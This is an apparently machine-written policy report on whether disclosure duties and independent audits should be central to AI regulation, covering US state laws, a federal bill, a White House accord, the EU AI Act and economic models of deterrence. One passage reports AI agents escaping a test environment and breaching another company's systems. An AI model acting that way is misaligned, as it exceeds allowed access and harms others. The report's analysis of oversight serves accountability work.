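# Are transparency and independent auditing the right central remedy for AI harms?

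## What AI audits and transparency duties are, and what is claimed for them

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system or the organisation behind it against stated claims, rules or standards, ending in a reported conclusion. A transparency obligation is a duty to disclose information about an AI system to the public, its users or a regulator. Both ideas predate AI. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to their investors, and traces safety audits to nineteenth-century factories.

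Many governments, developers and researchers now see disclosure and independent audits together as the main way to hold AI companies to account. This report examines the claim that they should be the core of AI policy, with other tools such as liability and licensing built around them. People who endorse this claim can mean that audits and disclosure are necessary, that they are the best first step, or that they are sufficient. Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the others.

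Supporters consider audits and transparency duties necessary because nobody outside a company can otherwise tell whether its promises are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They don't trust companies to assess themselves, but they also write that auditing complements regulation and doesn't replace it. Anthropic (2026), itself a frontier developer, writes in its policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough."

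Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, clearly states the "best first step" version of the argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the serious risks would take, so detailed rules might well have missed them. Disclosure was the right way to start because it would produce evidence for better-targeted laws. He now thinks that stage is over and wants mandatory third-party testing, with government power to block a release. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, instead treat government-mandated audits by professional auditors as a first step. Both arguments assume that the first step will lead to a second rather than just reduce the political pressure for one.

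Hardly anyone explicitly claims that transparency and auditing are sufficient. In its framework, Anthropic rejects that claim for transparency and asks for enforcement as well. Perhaps the closest thing to a defense is on CSIS's podcast page *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*, where the co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom presents private verification bodies as "the ideal AI governance model", but even Fathom wants courts or regulators to back the verifiers. The claim still matters because a government that requires reports and audits and does nothing more has adopted it in practice.

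Calling audits the "core of AI policy" claims more than that they are necessary. Blood tests are necessary in medicine, but nobody calls them the main remedy for disease. Audits should be central only if they reveal problems that somebody then fixes, and do so more reliably or more cheaply than the alternatives.

### The terms, and who does the auditing

An evaluation tests what an AI model does or can do, for example whether a chatbot will help a user write malicious code. It provides evidence for an audit but is not itself an audit. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

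Assurance is the umbrella term, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Some authors grade the result into assurance levels according to how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Certification is a formal statement, often a quality mark, that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a check by an accrediting body that certifiers and testers are competent and impartial. In product law, a conformity assessment is a check before sale, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements.

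People in the field do not use these words consistently. As late as 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the field, quoted Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute as saying that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The most persistent disagreement is about whether the auditor has to be independent.

Internal auditors work for the company they audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a dedicated internal team that examines a product before launch and can inform a decision to abandon it. Such a team can see training data and intermediate versions of a model that companies usually keep from outsiders as trade secrets, but it reports mainly to its own employer. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than "audit" when the product team assesses its own work.

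Contracted auditors are outsiders whom the auditee hires. Where the auditee both chooses and pays them, the arrangement goes by the name of the auditee-pays model, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that it gives the auditor a financial reason to go easy. A third-party auditor in the strict sense neither built nor uses the system and has no stake in the result. Everyday usage is looser, and plenty of "third-party" auditors live on the auditee's fees. (AI researchers sometimes call the contracted kind "second-party", which invites confusion, since ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses that term for a company auditing its own suppliers.)

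### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an employer uses software that reads résumés and recommends some applicants for interview, and someone commissions an audit of it for sex bias. The figures below are invented, but the steps are much the same as those that ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* sets out for audits in general.

The auditor begins with the scope, which specifies the software version, the jobs, and the groups to be compared. If age and disability fall outside it, even a careful report will contain nothing about them.

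An audit then needs criteria for judging the results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) defines one common measure, the demographic parity gap, as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A US rule of thumb uses a ratio instead, and treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Say the software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the gap is 9 percentage points and the ratio is 0.70. The software fails the four-fifths test but would pass a rule that allowed gaps of up to 10 percentage points, so the choice of criterion can largely determine the audit's conclusion.

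The auditor might use the records of real applicants as evidence, which the employer or the vendor has to hand over, or submit fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. Social scientists have tested human recruiters this second way for decades. Mökander recounts a 2004 experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. The auditor also needs a large enough sample. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the 95% margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 4 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure the gap is real. With 100 of each, the margin is about 12 points, and the auditor can't rule out that there is no gap.

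The audit ends with a report on whether this version of the software met the criterion for these jobs, preferably with the margin of error and a list of what the auditor left out. Other people then decide what to do. The employer may drop the software, the vendor may retrain it, a regulator may impose a fine, a rejected applicant may sue, or nobody may act. Diakopoulos's main point about audits is that they "produce information for others to act on" and guarantee nothing further.

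A report can look respectable even when one of these stages went badly. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of hiring-tool audits in New York City, which discuss how an audit can meet the city's legal requirements and still assess bias incompletely. Audit-washing is the deliberate use of a weak or narrow audit to make a poor system look acceptable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as a way for powerful interests to appear accountable without being so.

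### Who gets to see what

The rejected applicant in this example needs to know that software scored her and how to challenge the score. A regulator needs enough information to decide whether to open a case. The general public can use much less detail than either, and an auditor needs far more. "Transparency" covers all of these kinds of disclosure, which is one reason people who argue about it often mean different things.

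Anthropic's framework, for example, proposes different disclosures for different audiences. Developers would publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card (a document on a model's tests, abilities and limits) when they release a substantially more capable model. They could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They would also report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and those reports would be exempt from public-records laws. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models and question its staff, then publish a review that covers, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate. These rules would bind Anthropic itself, so they partly reflect what the company thinks it can accept.

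Brundage and colleagues argue against simply publishing everything because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential, and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. In an audit, a qualified outsider reads these details, and the public relies on the outsider's conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and whether that is an improvement depends on the auditor.

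People describe an auditor's access to the AI model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as any customer would. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word.

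More access helps with some questions more than others. Black-box access is enough to measure the hiring software's 9-point gap, provided the auditor has enough applicants, and Goyal and colleagues found in simulated audits that data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating gaps of this kind. But Diakopoulos points out that an auditor needs a model's weights to find out whether someone could remove its safety training by training it a little further. An auditor might also need things the box metaphor doesn't cover, such as training data, internal documents, interviews with staff, or time. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three worked through seven pre-agreed questions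 and could not query the main model involved.

### Which harms an audit can bring to light

Measurable faults in a product are the easiest for an audit to find. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran a diverse set of faces through commercial face-analysis services from companies such as IBM and Microsoft, and found them much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) discusses this case and two others. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture cropping seemed to favour white faces over black ones, and outside auditors found that an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student-grants agency, had a discriminatory effect. Black-box access was enough to test the face-analysis and cropping systems, while the Dutch auditors relied on data and documents from DUO.

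Failures in a company's practices are harder to detect from outside. A chatbot's answers won't show that model weights are poorly protected or that a safety team signed off early to meet a launch date. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which look at a system's properties and outputs, from process-oriented audits, which look at how the company governs itself and controls quality. Only process-oriented audits have much chance of catching these problems, and they depend on records and staff that the audited company controls.

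Rare severe events, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, are hard to rule out by testing, partly for statistical reasons. If an auditor runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with three failures in every ten thousand uses, which would mean a great many failures for a product with a billion users. This calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the tests resemble real use. Raji and colleagues mention the aerospace norm for critical systems, at most one failure in a billion hours of use. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, and aerospace engineers also trace each requirement through the design and list foreseeable failures in advance. An AI auditor has to reason indirectly too,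 by asking whether the model is capable of the dangerous act at all and whether the safeguards hold up under attack.

The remaining harms come from systems that work as intended. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because the health system had spent less on black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model, they write, was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and it would have passed an audit of how well it predicted costs.

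Researchers did, however, find and measure this harm once they compared the scores with how ill people were. To do that, they needed permission to question the target. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask, in every consequential audit, who chose a system's objective and who can contest it. They agree with the objection they expect, that auditors shouldn't make policy, but answer that the objective is already a policy choice. Even so, some effects may escape any audit. A surveillance system that no one should have built can have equal error rates for every group, and Diakopoulos notes that some harms become visible only over a long period. If much of the harm from AI is of this sort, a policy centred on audits could work as intended and still miss it.

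### The main camps

Advocates of frontier auditing, notably Miles Brundage and his nonprofit institute AVERI, want outside experts with deep, confidential access to examine entire frontier AI companies, not just their models.

Advocates of licensed private verifiers want government to set safety outcomes for AI systems and license competing bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether the systems meet them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out this design.

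Critics say audits distract from the question of whether to deploy a system at all. NYU Tandon's *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* warns that audits may be no more trustworthy than the systems they check.

A fourth group accepts audits only under certain conditions. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* welcomes audits but warns against empty ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* raises the possibility of accrediting auditors, and *Outsider Oversight* insists on effective participation by third parties.

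The first two camps overlap considerably. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists Fathom among AVERI's funders, and Fathom's Bri Treece is one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the camps differ in emphasis. Fathom wants verifiers to test the models with their own tools, and is dismissive of what it calls a "transparency audit", which only confirms that a company does what it claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify the company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

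## What recent laws and agreements require

Legislators have so far mostly chosen to check whether AI companies keep their own promises, rather than judge whether those promises are good enough. California and New York began by requiring frontier developers to publish their safety practices. In July 2026 Illinois went further and required them to hire an outsider to check that they follow those practices. The European Union regulates a far wider range of AI systems but lets the makers of most of them do their own assessments.

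### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both place their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), these large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model. Developers must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger.

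These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, whereas Latham & Watkins treats the definitions as the same. Hiring software that passes over women is therefore outside both laws, however many women it affects, though New York City has a separate law for such software.

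Fines reach $1 million in California. In New York they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state requires an audit. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment", and each developer decides how much to commit to. Readers can see what a developer has promised, but must rely on its word that it kept the promise.

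### What Illinois added

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, addresses that gap. It passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of it follows California's and New York's laws, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, but it adds an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must retain an independent third party to examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply.

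One of a developer's duties under the Act is to follow the framework it wrote itself, so it sets some of the criteria for its own audit. If a developer promises in its framework to run a demanding test for help with biological weapons before each release, but skips the test for one model, the auditor would have to describe the deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. The auditor could report full compliance if the developer had promised only a weak test and ran it every time. The Act limits this problem a little by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights, but the developer still chooses the thresholds.

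The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have been given the authority to do the job. This is probably the most demanding part of the audit. It moves the auditor from comparing documents towards examining the developer's processes.

Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises, limit their notes, and forbid them to copy or remove anything. How well this works will depend on who decides what is necessary when the auditor and the developer disagree.

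The independence rules allow a developer to pay its own auditor but exclude the crudest abuses of that arrangement. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The Act also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. This may leave few eligible auditors at first.

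Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. So the auditor sees material that the officials who enforce the law do not automatically get.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a person harmed by a model can't sue under it. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues list some of the violations that can be penalized, including not publishing or sending a required document, not having the audit done, and not reporting a critical safety incident. Their list doesn't include a bad audit result, although one could lead the attorney general to investigate. For the smallest company covered,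 $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the largest, it would be a negligible share, and bad publicity may well be a stronger deterrent.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's requirements if the state agency designates the federal one as substantially equivalent.

### Rules for the auditors themselves

California enacted two more laws in September 2026, both on third-party AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the governor's office (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

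*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the two bills, gives more detail. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency convenes working groups to write standards and procedures for verifiers. Under AB 1405, no person or company may offer or conduct an AI audit without being on the register. Fox-Sowell's article calls the laws "audit requirements", but the governor's office and the Coalition describe requirements for auditors, and neither describes any obligation for developers to hire one. California now has disclosure duties and a register of auditors, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to be audited.

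Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of verification organisations and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

Illinois has made audits compulsory from a fixed date and relies on "generally accepted" standards and practices, while California is developing standards first and has set no date for compulsory audits. If the Illinois date arrives before good standards exist, the first audits will depend heavily on the auditors' own judgement.

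### The federal bill

The most ambitious of the American texts, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte. Its text, dated 22 July 2026, still has blanks for the bill number and committee. Congress had not enacted it by late October, when the Transparency Coalition was still describing federal requirements as something for the future.

The bill has two tiers. A large frontier developer is one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. This definition would cover companies that spend heavily but fall short of the $500 million revenue test in the state laws. These developers would publish a framework and hire an outsider each year to audit their compliance with it, under terms that match those of Illinois almost word for word. The access clause is broader, since it names records,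 personnel and systems as well as materials, so an auditor would have a stronger claim to interview a safety engineer or query a model.

A very large frontier developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and mitigations are adequate, a broader job than the Illinois auditor has. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a report before the government saw it.

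Under the bill's odd definition, mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On a simple expected-value reading, the expected damage is $1 billion, and the model passes if its anticipated benefits are worth more than that. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 billion and the same model may fail. Weighing benefits against risk is the right test, but nobody can currently measure such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about one model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even ordinary evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to.

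The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A developer would still choose its verifier, but only from a licensed pool, and a verifier that was lenient with a client would risk its whole business.

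The maximum penalty for breaching the disclosure and audit duties is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its audit report 30 days late could owe $30 million.

Two clauses look like drafting mistakes. The Commerce Department must review the computing threshold every two years, considering factors including improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Those improvements reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows the department to raise it. The bill is also unclear about whether officials see the full compliance audit. One subsection gives them a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send them an unredacted version of anything the developers publish with redactions.

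### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

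- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts

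This design is sensible, and it is better than the Illinois law in one respect, because it makes a named group responsible for acting on what the auditor finds. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

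The accord does not specify who may serve as the external auditor and leaves each signatory to interpret the word "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not set out what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She imagines a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls, then accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. Illinois at least bars financial interests between auditor and auditee.

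### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and the type of system determines whether an outsider takes part in the assessment.

Most high-risk uses appear in a list that includes employment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. For nearly all of them, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules.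 The résumé-screening software in the earlier example would go through this procedure, and no outsider would have to review it before an employer used it.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the exception on the list. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has formally recognised, or official common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated, must do the assessment. The other high-risk group is AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The existing product check then also covers the AI requirements, and a notified body normally carries it out.

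Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a separate set of duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Models with "systemic risk" carry more. The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and their providers must run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model. None of this includes a compulsory annual audit by an outsider. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 does ask signatories to bring in independent evaluators for these models, with exceptions, and the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. (The EU's Digital Services Act does require yearly independent audits, but of very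 large online platforms and search engines.)

The EU differs most from the American states in its fines. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems or general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, about a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

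Much of this does not apply yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, which have applied since August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

### The instruments side by side

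| Instrument | Status | Whom it covers | Outside check | Maximum fine for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | None required | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 | As in California | Annual compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
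| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed September 2026 | Verifiers and auditors | Standards and a register, no duty to hire | None for developers |
| HB 797 (Virginia) | Study under way | A state commission | Possible licensing of verifiers | None |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Annual compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | $1 million per violation per day |
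| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Six companies | External auditor or evaluator, qualifications undefined | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of listed uses and regulated products | Self-assessment for most listed uses, outside body for most products and some biometrics | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Model providers | No routine audit, but the Commission can evaluate | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

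## Theory: when disclosure and verification should reduce harm

The economic case for disclosure and audits starts from the fact that sellers often know more about their products than buyers do. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how this can stop trade in used cars. In its example, put in dollars, owners value their cars at anywhere from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly over that range. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, but can't tell a good car from a bad one. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the better cars leave the market and the average one is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades,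 although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The market for AI hasn't collapsed like this, because customers can judge much of what they buy, such as whether a program the model wrote runs. But they can't see how well a developer guards its model weights or how hard it looked for dangerous abilities. Akerlof's reasoning suggests that developers will underinvest in these hidden qualities. A careful developer pays for all of its own testing but shares any resulting public trust with careless rivals.

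Sellers of good products have a reason to disclose their quality, though. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, nearly all of them will. Suppose four developers would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on some measure of safety. If none of them publishes its score, buyers assume each developer is average, at 60, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The other three average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 40, so the developer with 50 publishes, and buyers can work out that the last one is the worst. Economists call this unraveling.

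It works only if buyers can trust the scores. If the developer with a score of 30 can just as easily announce a 90, buyers learn nothing from announcements and have no reason to be suspicious of silence. Independent audits can verify the scores. In principle, this wouldn't require a law, because safe developers would want to buy audits and everyone else would have to explain why they hadn't.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review the many reasons why voluntary disclosure often fails in practice. One is that proving quality can be too expensive. If proving a score costs the equivalent of 15 points in the example, the developer with 50 won't publish, because publishing would gain it only 10, and buyers can't tell it from the developer with 30. Another is that bad news about one product can put buyers off the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain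 why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. An AI developer with good evidence that models like its own can help build weapons might hesitate to disclose it for the same reason. These failures are the main economic argument for making disclosure compulsory, although compulsory disclosure can cost more than it is worth when developers stay silent only because of the expense.

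All of this reasoning concerns buyers, which is a serious limitation because AI can also harm people who didn't buy it. Résumé software bought by an employer can wrongly reject an applicant, and the victims of an engineered virus may not be customers of the company whose model helped make it. Better information lets buyers protect themselves, but they may have little reason to protect anyone else, so somebody other than the buyer has to act on these harms.

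### From information to changed conduct

Disclosure or an audit reduces harm only if someone produces the relevant information, someone understands it, someone with power over the developer acts on it, and the developer changes its conduct in response. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 41% of the time.

A company can avoid having bad results to disclose by not running the tests. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a duty to disclose test results can lead companies to run fewer tests. A drug company that must publish every study of side effects may commission fewer of them, and an AI developer that never tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks has no alarming result to report. An auditor who only reads existing documents can't fix this, so either the law has to require the test or the auditor has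 to be able to run it.

Experiments can help show whether people are able to use disclosed information. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experimental market in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality "lemons". With no information, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy helped enough to offset a doubling in the share of lemons. But even with full information, which covered both accuracy and the quality of the system's data, they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything. Real disclosure also lacks two advantages of the experiment: the scores were guaranteed to be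 true, and a bad choice hurt only the person who made it.

An expert can make better use of disclosed information than a hotel guest or a hurried manager. *Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms can't be held accountable "without a critical audience", meaning people able and inclined to question what they see. An auditor is one such audience, but the people who understand a system are often not the ones with power over it. A rejected applicant may understand that the software is biased and still have no say in whether the employer uses it. The Illinois attorney general can sue, but won't automatically see all the evidence the auditor saw.

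Even a developer under real pressure may raise its score instead of improving the product. Dranove and Jin mention that public report cards can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which raises the hospitals' scores without making anyone healthier. Similarly, a developer could train a model to refuse the questions on a well-known safety test but not close variants of them.

Audits can reduce harm through deterrence. A developer that expects an auditor to find a fault, and expects to suffer for it, may fix the fault before the audit. This makes audits hard to judge by their findings, because a long run of clean audits could mean that developers are behaving well or that auditors aren't looking for faults.

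### When a developer will comply

Deterrence depends on a simple comparison. A developer that cares only about money will comply with a rule if

*a* × *d* × *S* > *C*

where *a* is the probability of an audit, *d* is the probability that the audit detects a violation, *S* is the sanction that follows, and *C* is what the developer saves by not complying.

Suppose the Illinois developer in the earlier example can launch two weeks earlier and make an extra $20 million by skipping its promised test for help with biological weapons. Audits are annual, so *a* is 1, and suppose the auditor has a 50% chance of noticing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Even if the attorney general always sues and wins the maximum, the expected fine is $500,000,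 far less than the $20 million gain, so the developer skips the test.

Better auditing alone can't change this result. Even if both probabilities were 1, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million. If the state treated the same conduct as five violations, with $3 million for each one after the first, the total would be $13 million, still less than the developer gained. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh the gain. The EU's turnover-based fines could easily reach that for a large developer.

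A company usually risks more than a fine. Suppose that if the auditor reports the skipped test, customers who bring in $60 million of profit will leave. Suppose also that skipping the test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster for which courts would award $5 billion in damages. That adds $5 million in expected damages whether or not the auditor notices anything, because the lawsuit would follow from the harm itself.

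| What the developer expects if it skips the test | Expected cost | Better off running the test (gain from skipping: $20 million)? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $0.5 million | No |
| Fine and lawsuits | $5.5 million | No |
| Fine and lost customers | $30.5 million | Yes |
| Fine, lawsuits and lost customers | $35.5 million | Yes |

In the last two rows, the fine makes up less than 2% of the expected cost, and the state could abolish it without changing the developer's decision, which depends on how customers react. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why customers' reactions matter in a real case. Business customers would probably care a great deal about an audit finding that their confidential data was poorly protected. They might care much less about a missed weapons test, because the danger is to strangers. Published audits should therefore deter best when paying customers bear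 the harm. The Illinois law covers only catastrophic risks, most of whose victims would be strangers, so the small size of the fine matters more there. Investors, employees and politicians might still react strongly, and a developer that fears tougher legislation has another reason to act responsibly.

Lawsuits could fill part of the gap. The Act leaves existing legal remedies untouched, and a plaintiff's lawyer would presumably ask for the audit report. The report could help or hurt the plaintiff, since a developer with a clean audit would offer it as proof of reasonable care. Damages beyond what the company could pay also add no deterrence, because it can't lose more than it has.

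Forced correction is another possible sanction. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an operator who must remove people's data from a trained model, which makes the model perform worse. If an auditor catches the operator doing too little, the operator pays a fine and must finish the removal. In the Illinois example, the equivalent would be an order to withdraw the model and run the test, which would cost the developer the $20 million it had gained. The order alone wouldn't be a sufficient deterrent, because half the time nobody notices and the developer keeps the money, but it halves the fine needed, from $40 million to $20 million. The enforcement section of the Illinois Act provides for money penalties and doesn't mention such orders.

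### When an auditor will report honestly

So far the auditor has reported whatever it found. An auditor who depends on the developer for work also has something to lose. Let *q* be the probability that an honest bad report costs the auditor the client, and *V* the profit it expects from that client in future years. Let *r* be the probability that somebody re-checks the audit and exposes a false pass, and *P* what exposure would cost. A purely self-interested auditor reports honestly if

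*r* × *P* > *q* × *V*

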